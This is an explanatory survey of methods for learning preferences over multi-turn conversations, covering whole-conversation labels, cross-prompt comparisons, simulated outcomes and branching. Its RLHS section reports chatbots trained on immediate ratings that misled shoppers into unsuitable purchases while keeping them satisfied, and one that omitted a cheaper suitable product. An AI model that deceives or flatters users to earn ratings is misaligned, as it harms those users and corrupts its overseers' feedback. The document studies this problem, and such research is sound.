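Whole-conversation labels alone helped the smaller model only a little, and nearly all of its improvement came from how MTPO used them. The labels alone helped the larger model a lot.

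The researchers also tested how much foresight could help. They labelled single replies by continuing the conversation from each one and comparing the endings, so the judge saw the outcome instead of guessing it. With a smaller model as the judge, RLHF on these labels won 48.5% of the time against RLHF on labels based on guessed outcomes, and lost 59% of the time to RLHF on whole conversations. Lang and colleagues suggest that the labels go out of date because they depend on how the assistant continued the conversation at the time of labelling, and training changes the assistant. They also note that labels on single replies never compare one path through the conversation with another.

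These win rates measure how well the teaching matches Gemini's judgments of a good lesson, since Gemini both supplied the labels and served as the judge in the table. They don't show that anyone learned more, because the student was a small language model. Lang and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

Lang and colleagues also tested MTPO in the Car Dealer environment, where the assistant sells a car to a simulated customer and its reward is the price. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which saw the price after every sale, averaged 58.4. MTPO, which learned only which of two sales was better, averaged 57.1. When MTPO and RLHF both learned from a fixed set of comparisons, MTPO reached 58.6 and RLHF 53.2. The comparisons followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly in this test, which should have favoured RLHF. Lang and colleagues think a preference model may generalise better than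 a reward model, but they don't test why. The test measures how well the methods learn to get a high price, a goal the customer might not share.

### Which reply earned the label

A comparison of two ten-round conversations gives one label for twenty replies. If the woman preferred the first conversation because of its seventh reply, the label also counts in favour of the other nine. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

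Averaging over many conversations solves it in principle, since a good reply turns up more often in winning conversations than in losing ones, but this can take a lot of data. Suppose that asking what she would miss raises the chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and everything else is noise. A developer would need about 800 conversations with the question and 800 without it to tell those rates apart with reasonable confidence. If raters who compare the two replies directly pick the question 73% of the time, about 20 comparisons are enough to show that they like it better. But these comparisons are useful only if what raters like in the reply is what makes the conversation go well.

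MTPO assigns credit to each reply using a second model, the value model, which estimates the chance of winning at each point in a conversation. A reply's credit is the change in that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 50% at the start, 60% after the first exchange, 58% after the second and 30% after the third, and the conversation loses after the fourth. The four replies get credits of +10, −2, −28 and −30 points, which add up to the fall from 50% to 0. Training can then discourage the last two replies without discouraging the first. But the value model learns from the same sparse labels, so its early estimates are rough. A reply can also be blamed for something odd the user wrote, or credited for a gamble that paid off.

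A more direct solution is to ask people about both single turns and whole conversations. In *INTERMT*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) had 30 full-time annotators judge conversations that mix text and images. Language models wrote both sides of the conversations, which branch from 15,604 starting questions. The annotators judged single turns on four points, such as text quality and fit with the context, and whole conversations on five, such as completeness and whether the assistant recognised the crucial steps. The dataset has 32,459 sets of preference annotations.

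Ratings of single turns and of whole conversations can disagree. Chen and colleagues describe conversations in which each reply scored well and seemed plausible, but the assistant drifted away from what the user wanted and left out key steps. Labels on single turns would reward those replies.

When Chen and colleagues trained judge models on the annotations, however, models trained on single turns did better than models trained on whole conversations. This appears to contradict Lang and colleagues' findings, but the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues tested how well a model predicts human judgements from a limited supply of human labels, while Lang and colleagues used a language model that could easily supply labels and measured the quality of the resulting conversations. Whole-conversation labels may well be right on average but too noisy to learn from unless there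 are a lot of them. Chen and colleagues also report that judge models trained on whole conversations predicted preferences about turns better than models trained on turns predicted preferences about whole conversations, which suggests that the conversation labels contain plenty of information.

Language models could not replace the human annotators. Agreement between the models and people was around 60% for single turns and markedly lower for whole conversations. On a benchmark made from the data, five models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, picked the same option as people 50% to 55% of the time at both levels, which is close to chance. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Training on a language model's verdicts about whole conversations, as Lang and colleagues did, relies on this kind of judgement.

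### Making worse conversations on purpose

Developers don't need human raters or model judges if they know in advance which of two conversations is worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) create such pairs automatically in *MUSIC*. They start from existing preference data, in which the two conversations in a pair nearly always differ only in the last reply. They cut off a conversation at a random turn and have Gemini 1.5 Pro continue it twice, playing both the user and the assistant for up to five more turns.

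In one continuation the assistant answers normally. In the other, a hidden instruction at every turn tells it to make up a similar but different question and answer that one well. The instruction is left out of the finished conversation, so the assistant seems to keep slightly missing the point. The simulated user responds to each continuation separately, so the two don't share user messages as they do on the arena sites. The normal continuation counts as the preferred one.

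Li and colleagues added about 31,000 of these pairs to 73,000 ordinary ones and trained a reward model on them with the Bradley–Terry rule, using the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They trained another on the ordinary pairs only. They then tested each reward model in three-round conversations, where it picked each of the assistant's replies from two, four or eight candidates. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the finished conversations and preferred those guided by the model trained with the extra pairs. That model's lead mostly grew with the number of candidates.

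On RewardBench, which mostly tests single replies, the extra pairs raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.2%. Accuracy rose from 78.6% to 82.5% on reasoning problems and fell from 91.9% to 91.6% on ordinary chat. The gain in reasoning surprised the researchers, who guess that seeing coherent conversations helps a model judge a chain of steps.

The pairs connect replies that follow different prefixes, which shared-prefix comparisons don't do. The test with the steered assistant doesn't use this information, though. At each round the reward model ranks replies to one prefix, so a constant added to every score for that prefix would cancel, and a model with badly mismatched scores for different branches could still do well. A test of whole-conversation judgement would have the reward model score finished conversations that took different paths and compare its ranking with people's.

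The pairs also cover only one kind of difference. An assistant that misreads every question is worse at every turn, so a reward model can learn to spot it without considering the conversation as a whole. By contrast, the student's two tutors both reply sensibly, one declining the pact and the other agreeing to it, and the difference only appears two weeks later. Li and colleagues list their reliance on language models and the short conversations as limitations, and suggest adding human judgements.

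### The shared opening and the simulated user

In all of these training methods, the two conversations being compared share a starting point, which is a topic in MTPO, a starting question in INTERMT and a cut-off conversation in MUSIC. Such comparisons can put all conversations with the same opening on a common scale, but they don't connect conversations with different openings. This does no harm if the user's opening doesn't depend on the assistant.

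A user's opening message often depends on the assistant's earlier behavior, because people come back. A chemistry student whose tutor gave hints last week may open with "can you check my reasoning?", and one whose tutor gave answers may open with "now do number 12". A developer who compares conversations that share one of these openings will learn how best to respond to that request. They won't learn whether it is better for a student to arrive with one request or the other, which the tutor's behavior last week affected.

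The user is usually a language model as well. For example, the prompt that generated the students in Education Dialogue described one who prefers class discussion "and gets anxious otherwise". A teacher model can learn to satisfy that student quickly, but this gives it no practice with real students, who may stop reading a lecture they dislike, or say that everything is clear to get the lesson over with. Rooein and colleagues had chat logs and personality surveys from 110 students who used an ordinary chatbot tutor at a high school in Verona. They had too little time and access to participants for a second round, so their new tutor has only taught simulated students.

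## Comparing conversations that began differently

To find out whether a chemistry student who starts with "can you check my reasoning?" is better off than one who starts with "now do number 12", researchers have to compare conversations that don't share even a first message. They have collected comparisons between replies to different prompts, but mostly to get more training data or cleaner labels. The meaning of such a comparison depends a good deal on the exact question the raters answer.

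### How one comparison joins two groups

Suppose raters have compared two replies to "can you check my reasoning?", P1 and P2, and put P1 one point ahead. They have also compared two replies to "now do number 12", Q1 and Q2, and put Q1 two points ahead. Nothing yet connects the P scores with the Q scores. Now raters compare P2 with Q1 and pick each half the time, so P2 and Q1 have the same score. P1 must then be three points ahead of Q2, and raters should pick P1 over Q2 95% of the time, although nobody has compared them.

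A thousand prompts with two replies each allow nearly two million comparisons between replies to different prompts. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and raters have compared the two replies to each prompt, 999 of these comparisons are enough to put all 2,000 replies on one scale, provided that they link all the prompts together.

Each link needs many judgments, though. A hundred judgments of an evenly matched pair estimate the gap with a typical error of about 0.2 points. If the 999 links form one long chain, the typical error between its two ends is more than 6 points, which makes the scale useless for comparing them. Comparing one reply from each group with a single reference reply works better, because any two groups are then only two links apart and the typical error is about 0.3. But the reference has to be close in quality to the replies it is compared with. At a gap of 3 points, a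 hundred judgments give a typical error of nearly 0.5 for each link.

Real preference datasets are much sparser than this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* notes that they usually contain one comparison for every two replies. Estimating a separate score for each reply from random pairs would take many comparisons per reply. A reward model can work with fewer because it predicts scores from the text, so a link between two prompts also helps it score replies to similar prompts.

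### Asking people to compare across prompts

Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, tested whether people can compare replies to different prompts. They used summaries of Reddit posts and answers to single questions from Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness preferences. Each prompt came with two replies, and the researchers picked one at random and paired it with a reply to another prompt. They paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers $720 for 2,000 comparisons, some between replies to the same prompt and some across prompts, with two workers judging each. They also spent $100 to collect about 50,000 comparisons from GPT-3.5.

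Some pairs combined two replies that had both won their original comparisons, or two that had both lost. Annotators picked a winner in 71% of these pairs and called the other 29% ties. In one pair of losing replies, the first user asks why a dog without fleas keeps scratching, and the assistant suggests dry skin and a bath. The second user asks for chili recipes, and the assistant says it has no experience of cooking. The rater preferred the reply about the dog because it at least answered the question.

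Other pairs matched a reply that had won its earlier comparison with one that had lost a different comparison. Annotators preferred the earlier winner only about half the time, preferred the loser in 19% of cases, and called 28% ties. A reply can win because the alternative was worse. One would expect this result if the two groups have different constants, though Bansal and colleagues found it surprising.

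Workers agreed less when the prompts differed. For the summaries, two workers agreed 69% of the time on replies to the same post and 62% on replies to different posts. For the helpfulness questions, they agreed 70.1% of the time when the prompts were the same and 68.8% when they differed. If the researchers divided the 2,000 comparisons evenly, each figure is based on about 500, so the 1.3-point difference could easily be chance. The 7-point difference for summaries is less likely to be chance. Comparing summaries of two different posts requires reading both, which is more work and leaves more room for error.

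### Joint preference optimisation

Bansal and colleagues then trained a model on these comparisons with a method they call joint preference optimisation (JPO). DPO, which trains directly on compared pairs, asks how much more likely the model has become to write a reply, given the prompt. JPO asks how much more likely it has become to write the prompt and the reply together. Its implicit score for reply *y* to prompt *x* is

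β log[π(*x*, *y*) / *p*₀(*x*, *y*)],

where π is the model in training, *p*₀ is the starting model and β sets the scale. Training raises the score of the preferred pair relative to the other, using the Bradley–Terry rule. Since π(*x*, *y*) = π(*x*) π(*y* | *x*), the score splits into two parts:

β log[π(*y* | *x*) / *p*₀(*y* | *x*)] + β log[π(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*)].

The first part of JPO's score is DPO's score. The second part depends only on the prompt, so it is a prefix constant. When both replies answer the same prompt, the second part cancels and JPO becomes DPO. When the prompts differ, it doesn't cancel, and the model can fit the raters' choices partly by changing the probability it assigns to each prompt.

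Storing this information in π(*x*), the probability the model gives the prompt, is odd for a single question, because the user writes the prompt and the assistant only has to answer it. It would make more sense for conversations, where *x* can include the assistant's earlier replies. π(*x*) then includes the probability of sending those replies, so training on a preference between two histories would change the early choices that led to them. It would also change the model's predictions of the user's messages, which a developer would probably want to exclude. Bansal and colleagues only used prompts with one message, so they didn't test any of this.

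They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on GPT-3.5's labels. For each of 500 new prompts, GPT-3.5 then compared the trained model's answer with the reference answer in the dataset. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 preferred the trained model's answer.

| Training | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
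| JPO | 72.9% | 75.0% |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on questions, but it also had about twice as many comparisons because it learned from both same-prompt and cross-prompt ones. When the total was held fixed and half of the comparisons were cross-prompt, JPO still led DPO by 4.2 points on summaries. Training on cross-prompt comparisons alone gave 71.7%, so they are at least as useful as same-prompt comparisons for this task.

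On the broader benchmark AlpacaEval 2, JPO scored 1.8 points higher than DPO, but the researchers collected no new comparisons for that test. They paired winning replies to some prompts with losing replies to others and assumed the winning reply was always better. Their annotators had preferred the winning reply in only about half of such pairs.

These results are from 2024 and used a small model, with a now-obsolete language model as both labeller and judge. They show that cross-prompt comparisons can improve replies to single prompts. The test always compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't measure whether the trained model has learned which prompts are better to be in.

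### Whether the labels are cleaner

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, also from 2024, gives a theoretical reason to expect better labels from cross-prompt pairs. Raters make fewer mistakes when one reply is much better than the other. Two replies from one model to the same prompt tend to be about equally good. Replies to different prompts differ more in quality on average, because the model also handles some prompts better than others, so more of the labels are correct.

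Suppose the difference in quality between two replies to the same prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Raters who follow the logistic rule then pick the better reply about 67% of the time. If average reply quality varies between prompts as much as quality varies within a prompt, the variance of the difference doubles for replies to different prompts, and raters pick the better reply about 73% of the time.

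The gain depends on how much prompts really differ. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that differences between prompts account for 26% of the variation in human helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer and almost none in HelpSteer2. By the same calculation, cross-prompt pairs would raise accuracy by about two points in HelpSteer and not at all in HelpSteer2.

The proof also assumes that a rater's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap, so two replies to different prompts are as easy to compare as two replies to the same prompt when the gap is the same. Bansal and colleagues' agreement figures are evidence against this, because raters agreed less often when the replies were to different prompts. They should have agreed more often if those gaps were larger and the comparison no harder.

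The experiments couldn't detect this problem because no people took part. An existing reward model acted as the rater, with random errors added. It made more errors on close pairs than on clear ones, but comparing replies to different prompts was no harder for it. The researchers trained new reward models on 40,000 of its choices, then used each one to pick the best of 500 replies to a prompt. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs did better across six language models and two datasets. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs were nearly tied, and it mostly disappeared when the researchers paired the best of ten replies with the worst. Random pairs were about as closely matched as the nearly tied ones, so the problem of uninformative pairs is probably common.

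Using a reward model as the rater adds another difficulty. If the model learned from shared-prefix comparisons, as most do, its scores for each prefix include an arbitrary constant, which partly determines its choices between replies to different prompts. Picking the best of 500 replies to one prompt wouldn't reveal this, because all 500 scores include the same constant.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, cautioned against making gaps too large. We learn little about how good either player is by watching a world chess champion beat a beginner. The information in one comparison is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of the more likely answer. A pair with a gap of 3 therefore gives less than a quarter of the information of a pair with a gap of 1, although its labels are much cleaner.

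They therefore looked for pairs that differ in content but are reasonably close in quality. Allowing pairs across prompts gives a developer far more to choose from. With 500 prompts and ten replies to each, 22,500 pairs share a prompt, out of more than 12 million pairs in all. All eight selection methods they tried learned more efficiently with cross-prompt pairs. The method that gained most picked the pairs whose outcome was hardest to predict with the current reward model. Reward models simulated the raters in this study too.

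### Two questions about the same pair

Bansal and colleagues told workers to decide "which response is better for the posed instruction". As an example, they said they wanted to know whether the model had summarised paragraph A better than paragraph B. On the form, workers then had to choose "the preferred instruction, response pair", which could mean something else, but most workers probably followed the longer explanation and graded each reply against its own prompt.

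A rater could also say which conversation she would rather have had. Suppose that in one conversation the assistant tells the woman with the job offer to bluff about a rival offer. The employer withdraws the job, and the assistant writes an excellent letter of apology for her. In the other, the assistant tells her to ask for another week. The employer agrees, and the assistant writes a somewhat stiff thank-you note.

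| Conversation | Value of the situation before the last reply | How well the last reply handles it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluff, withdrawn offer, letter of apology | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Extra week, thank-you note | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A rater picks the apology 88% of the time if she judges which reply better answers its own request, but the thank-you note 88% of the time if she judges which conversation she would rather have had. Both answers are reasonable, and both put the two groups of replies on a common scale.

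Only the second answer helps the assistant choose between advising a bluff and advising a delay, because it includes the 4 points by which one situation is better than the other. Comparisons within each situation leave out this constant. Grading adds a different constant, which reflects how well the replies meet the standard for their situation but not whether the situation was worth getting into. If raters graded the two pieces of advice alike, an assistant that learned to maximise grades could come to favour the bluff, because the bluff creates an occasion for a better letter.

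Grades are the better measure when the assistant had no part in creating the situation. A developer choosing which examples to train on wants good replies to hard prompts as well as easy ones, and the value of the situation would only distort that choice. If one user wants help with a wedding speech and another with an obituary for her father, nearly everyone would rather have the conversation about the wedding, but that preference isn't evidence of how well the assistant replied.

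### A common scale of grades

Later methods also mostly produce grades. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) lets a rater reject every reply. The rejection option gets a score of 0, so a positive score means that a reply is good enough for its prompt. This is useful because the best of several replies may still be bad. But the standard for "good enough" can differ from prompt to prompt, and setting it to 0 everywhere removes that difference from the scores. A reply that just passes would score 0 both after the withdrawn offer and after the extra week.

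Real users' reactions are harder to classify. Peng and colleagues trained their reward model on about 186,000 replies, labelled by how satisfied the user seemed in the next message. An irritated user may be reacting to the reply or to the situation. For instance, users are often annoyed when an assistant properly refuses a harmful request. They would rather have had a different conversation, but someone grading the refusal would approve of it.

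Peng and colleagues sided with the grader. They used a language model to find negative reactions to proper refusals, and corrected 572 labels. This small correction had a large effect. On test items where the right reply was a refusal, their smaller model chose it 90.4% of the time with the correction and 28.5% without it. On harmless requests, it chose the helpful reply 72.0% of the time with the correction and 97.0% without it. A reward model trained on users' satisfaction therefore depends heavily on how its developers treat cases where the two questions have opposite answers.

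Newer language models don't reliably reproduce people's grades across prompts either. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate replies in HelpSteer2, ten times each. About half of the variation in the models' ratings was between prompts, while people's ratings hardly varied between prompts. The models' ratings still varied this way when the researchers replaced the prompts with one fixed instruction, so the models were probably responding to features of the replies. A developer who used these models to link prompts would be adding differences that the human raters didn't see.

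### Conversations that met different needs

Even with the right question, some pairs are hard to compare. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a request for a fried rice recipe, which calls for help, and a request for help stealing a neighbour's wifi, which calls for a refusal. They expect raters to favour one kind of reply regardless of quality, so they suggest comparing only prompts that are fairly similar. Dissimilar prompts would then be compared only indirectly, through a series of similar ones, and the errors in those comparisons would add up.

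Harmless conversations can also be hard to compare. The woman might be able to say whether she would rather have had the conversation about the job or one about what to cook on Sunday. She would probably pick the job because the stakes are higher, even if the assistant helped her less with it, so her answer would mostly measure how much each need matters to her. Asking which conversation left her better off than she would have been without it comes closer to what a developer wants to know. But she has to guess what she would have done on her own, and a stranger reading the log can hardly guess at all.

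A tie can also mean that the rater couldn't compare the two conversations. Bansal and colleagues' only option for a tie was that both pairs were "equally answered well or bad", so a worker who couldn't compare two conversations had to choose a winner or call them equal. Treating such a tie as equality puts both groups at the same level, which the rater didn't mean. A developer could offer "can't compare" as a separate answer, as Christiano and colleagues did with video clips, or test ties by improving one conversation slightly. If a rater thinks a cooking conversation and a job conversation are exactly equal, correcting a small mistake in the recipe should make her prefer the cooking one. If she still calls it a tie, she probably didn't mean that they were equal.

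The comparison is most meaningful when the same person had the same need and the conversations differed because of the assistant's behaviour. The two chemistry students come close to this, since they have the same exam, but one arrives wanting her reasoning checked and the other wants number 12 done. A student can say which position she would rather be in three weeks before the exam, though if she has had only one kind of tutor, she will have to imagine the other.

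## Branching a conversation and simulating what follows

A chemistry student who has had only one kind of AI tutor knows little about learning with another kind. A developer can return to a turn where the tutor could have replied differently, write that other reply, and have a simulated student continue from there. The two conversations are identical up to that reply, and an evaluator can compare how they end.

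### The procedure

1. Take a conversation and choose a turn at which the assistant replied.
2. Keep everything before that turn and write two or more alternative replies.
3. Continue each branch, with a simulated user writing the user's messages and the assistant writing its own, for a fixed number of turns or until the conversation ends.
4. Have a person or a model judge the outcomes.
5. Record the verdict at the turn where the branches parted.

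In the job-offer example, the developer keeps the woman's opening message, uses the question and the table as the two replies, and has a language model play the woman after each reply. A developer can use the judgment of the two endings in two ways.

One option is to keep the ordinary pair of replies after a shared prefix but relabel it, using the endings to decide which reply won. The clarifying-question study by Zhang and colleagues did this for a single exchange. Under the first set of values, the endings after the question are worth 1 and 0, and those after the table are worth 4 and 3. An assistant that is equally likely to choose either ending therefore averages 0.5 after the question and 3.5 after the table. The table then wins the pair 95% of the time, even if most people would have picked the question before seeing any endings. Any method that trains on pairs can use the new labels.

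The other option is to ask a rater which finished branch she would rather have had. The label then applies to two whole conversations. A rater who compares the better ending after the question (worth 1) with the worse ending after the table (worth 3) picks the one after the table 88% of the time, and her choice helps to put the two endings on one scale. MTPO learns from comparisons like this, with a simulated student writing the other side of the conversation.

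Relabelled pairs still don't determine the constant that can be added to the scores of all replies to the same conversation history. Comparisons of finished branches are therefore safer training data if training adds up scores over a conversation.

### Feedback after simulated consequences

Earlier sections treated a rater's forecast as a guess that might be wrong. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLHS* that the assistant can also influence it. The forecast depends partly on what the assistant has just told her, so the assistant can earn a higher rating by giving better advice or by making her more optimistic, and training on immediate ratings rewards both.

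Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation shows the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a verdict. A simulated person reads the conversation and acts on it, but the outcome comes from a world model that doesn't receive the conversation as input. The assistant's claims can therefore affect the outcome only through what the person does.

The main test was a shopping task. A customer needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution, and the store has three models. The chatbot can see each one's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified, but the customer has to ask about the features. She then buys one or leaves. Her real utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if the item lacks what she needed. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so paying $1,860 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,438 gives 0.77.

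Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, simulated both the customer and the judge. It read conversations with two stores' chatbots and picked the store with the more satisfactory service. With immediate feedback, it judged after deciding what to buy. With hindsight, it was also told whether the purchase met the requirement before it judged. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter chatbot after reinforcement learning, with both measures on a scale from −1 to 1.

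| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | Real utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After simulated consequences | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After consequences simulated by the chatbot's own small model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something without the feature they needed, and they were almost perfectly satisfied with the service.

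Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, which they had trained with DPO, one on each kind of feedback. Each person rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether their item was suitable. Buyers could then return the item, and these returns gave the regret rate.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated consequences |
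|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differ, although one chatbot was misleading people. This is a problem for whole-conversation comparisons as well as shared-prefix ones, because harm can come after a conversation ends. If a woman moves to another city because of bad advice, for example, someone who reads the whole conversation still has to predict the harm.

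The training also affected unrelated tasks. On a test of whether a model can spot made-up answers, accuracy fell from 57% to 50% after training on immediate feedback, but was 58% after training on simulated consequences.

The shopping task suits the method because the consequences can be looked up in a product list. No list records whether the woman will be happy in the new city, so a language model would have to write that outcome. If its input includes the assistant's assurance that her sister will visit every month, the model may well include those visits in the story, and the feedback would again reflect the assistant's optimism. A developer can try to prevent this by using one model to simulate the woman and another, without access to the conversation, to generate the outcome.

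The outcome of one branch also doesn't reveal what the customer missed. Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model had them, though a $770 model did too. She bought the $950 model, which met her requirement, and nothing she learned afterwards gave her a reason to complain. A second branch in which the chatbot mentions the $770 model would expose the omission if someone compared the two branches.

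### Looking a few messages ahead

*Preference Tree Optimization* (Baruch, Butman and colleagues, 2026) trains a chatbot in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people change habits such as smoking. At every turn of a conversation, the counsellor model writes several replies. The counsellor and a simulated patient continue the conversation from each reply for a few messages, and an evaluator scores the branches. The best and worst replies become a training pair if their scores differ by at least 0.1, and the conversation goes on from the best one.

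DPO then trains the counsellor on the pairs, and the improved counsellor generates the next batch. Lang and colleagues suspected that labels in their own test of simulated endings went out of date as the assistant changed, and generating a new batch each round should help with this.

The researchers ran seven rounds of training with a look-ahead of five messages and seven with none. GPT-3.5 played 96 patients, who differed in age, problem and willingness to cooperate, and was also the evaluator. The table gives average scores for the base model (Llama 2) and for the best counsellor from each kind of training.

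| Counsellor | Session satisfaction | Working alliance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.521 | 3.385 | 3.453 |
| No look-ahead | 3.969 | 3.585 | 3.777 |
| Look-ahead of five messages | 4.190 | 3.775 | 3.982 |

About 60% of the improvement came without look-ahead. The remaining gap in the final score could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Of the score's two parts, only working alliance, the patient's sense of a bond with the counsellor, differs significantly. The counsellor with look-ahead scored higher after each of the seven rounds, which makes a real effect more plausible, though the rounds aren't independent because each builds on the one before.

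Five messages cover only a small part of conversations that averaged between 34 and 44 turns, so the label on an early reply reflects little of how the conversation ends. The evaluator's questionnaire also rewards the counsellor chatbot for claiming to have feelings, because it includes the statement that the therapist "shared its feelings with me".

The evaluator scores every branch on the same scale, so its scores can be compared across prefixes, as ratings can, but Baruch and colleagues keep only which reply won. If the evaluator applies its scale consistently, keeping the scores too would give some evidence about the prefix constants with almost no extra work.

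### Searching the tree

In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) use Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in programs that play Go, to follow branches to the end of the conversation. One of their assistants gives emotional support, and the other tries to persuade someone to donate up to $2 to charity.

At each step the assistant writes three candidate replies, and a simulated user responds once to each. To decide which branch to extend, the search picks the reply with the highest value of

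*Q*/*N* + √2 × √(ln *M* / *N*),

where *N* is the number of visits to the reply so far, *Q* is the total reward from conversations that passed through it, and *M* is the number of visits to the assistant's previous message. The first term favours replies that have worked, and the second favours replies that the search has hardly tried. After 30 visits to the previous message, a reply with 6 successes in 10 visits gets 1.42 and one with 1 success in 2 visits gets 2.34, so the search extends the less familiar reply.

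When a conversation ends, its reward goes to every reply along the path. In emotional support, a conversation succeeds if the simulated user has no negative feelings left to express. In the charity task, the reward is the donation divided by $2. Each reply's score estimates the chance that a conversation that includes it will succeed. Two replies to the same prefix become a training pair.

Two people judged 160 of these pairs from each task. They could call a tie, but the search always picked a winner. Fleiss's kappa for agreement among the two people and the search was 0.67 for emotional support and 0.59 for persuasion. These figures combine the two people's agreement with each other and their agreement with the search, so they don't show how often the search matched a person.

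When the human and search labels differed, the human label was often a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the annotators couldn't anticipate how the conversation would develop, whereas the search labels take later turns into account. If so, these ties show where shared-prefix labels leave out information about later turns.

The ties could also be correct, and the search may have separated equally good replies by luck. Suppose 60% of conversations succeed after one reply and 50% after another. If a developer runs one conversation from each and keeps the pair only when the results differ, 40% of the labels favour the worse reply. Ranking the two correctly 95% of the time would take about 130 conversations from each. The search averages over many of the assistant's continuations, but it draws only one user response to each message. Showing annotators the finished branches for the tied pairs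 would test the two explanations. If they chose ties because they couldn't foresee how the conversations would go, they should now agree with the search.

Training on the pairs raised the share of simulated users who expressed all their feelings from 64% to 80%, and the average simulated donation from $0.58 to $1.29, while conversations stayed about the same length. The charity wanted larger donations, but a donor may prefer a conversation in which she kept her money. Wang and colleagues also collected human ratings of the emotional-support assistant, but their text and one of their tables contradict each other on whether people rated it higher before or after training.

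### Branches as experiments

Developers can also use branches to measure the effect of a single reply, without training a model. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play users talking to nine chatbots, in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as getting the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief. A judge model scored each reply from 1 (no concerning behaviour) to 10 (clearly harmful), and scores tended to rise as conversations went on.

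The researchers then found the first reply in each conversation that scored 7 or more. For 518 conversations (482 according to a figure caption), Claude rewrote that reply to make it safer. Both versions then continued for five more replies, with the same chatbot and the same instructions for the simulated user. Replies in the rewritten branch scored 0.41 points lower on average, and the gap didn't shrink significantly over the five replies.

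The two branches are identical up to the rewritten reply, so apart from chance that reply caused the difference between them. The difference is a rough measure of how much better a position one reply leaves the conversation in than the other, which a choice between the two replies doesn't show. The effect is modest on a ten-point scale, but the simulated users had instructions to push each chatbot towards a failure and kept doing so after the rewrite. The judge scored these later exchanges without reading what came before, so it would miss a reply that is harmful only in context.

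In another test, Weilnhammer and colleagues rewrote the user's message just before the concerning reply, and the chatbot's next reply was much safer. Such rewrites help find causes, but a developer can't use them to decide which reply to train, since the assistant doesn't choose what the user writes.

In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) branch conversations to build a test set with known answers. They simulated 2,134 dialogues in which an agent follows a set procedure, such as booking an apartment viewing. They then re-ran each dialogue with the same random seed, which reproduces the opening apart from occasional small rewordings, and gave the agent a hidden instruction just before the fork. The instruction makes the agent follow the wrong procedure, take steps in the wrong order, pursue a different goal or add a conflicting one. They introduced each of these four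 faults at four positions, which gives 16 forks per dialogue and 36,278 dialogues in all, including the originals.

A dialogue that forks early should stray further from the procedure than one that forks late. Thirty annotators confirmed this by rating a sample of dialogues out of 100 for how well they followed the procedure, without knowing how the researchers had built them. For three of the four faults, the dialogues with the earliest forks averaged 14 and those with the latest averaged 58, compared with 94 for the original dialogues.

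Burdisso and colleagues also tested whether software can recover this order from the text. Comparing dialogues by a single numerical summary of each one's meaning gave rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.75, depending on the language model that made the summaries. Matching the dialogues turn by turn gave 0.81 to 0.85. A fork and its original share most of their subject matter, so a method that mainly measures topic can miss how differently they unfold. A reward model that scores finished conversations might have the same weakness, though the study did not test one.

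Users don't necessarily prefer the dialogue that follows the procedure. Someone who has already given her name may be glad if the agent skips a step, but the benchmark would still count the dialogue as faulty. To turn the forks into preference data, a developer would have to ask people which version they would rather have had.

### People who branch their own conversations

Users branch conversations too. In ChatGPT and Claude, a user can edit an earlier message and continue from the new version, or ask for a fresh reply to the same message. ChatGPT also lets her copy a conversation up to a chosen point into a new chat, so that both versions stay open.

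A user who asks for a fresh reply and continues from it is making an ordinary shared-prefix choice. But if the woman with the job offer is four rounds into talking about her sister, then returns to her opening message and adds "just give me a table", she gives up a conversation she has seen for one she expects to be better. If she works with the table for a while and then goes back to the conversation about her sister, her choice is close to a state preference, because she has seen both conversations and chosen which one to continue.

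However, she may have gone back because she noticed a typo or remembered a detail about the pension. She may also have left a branch because it had already solved her problem, which would be a good sign. Editing her message makes the two branches differ in more than the assistant's behaviour, and she enters the later branch knowing what she learned in the earlier one. Users who are content, or who give up and close the window, don't rewind, so the data would come from an unusual group.

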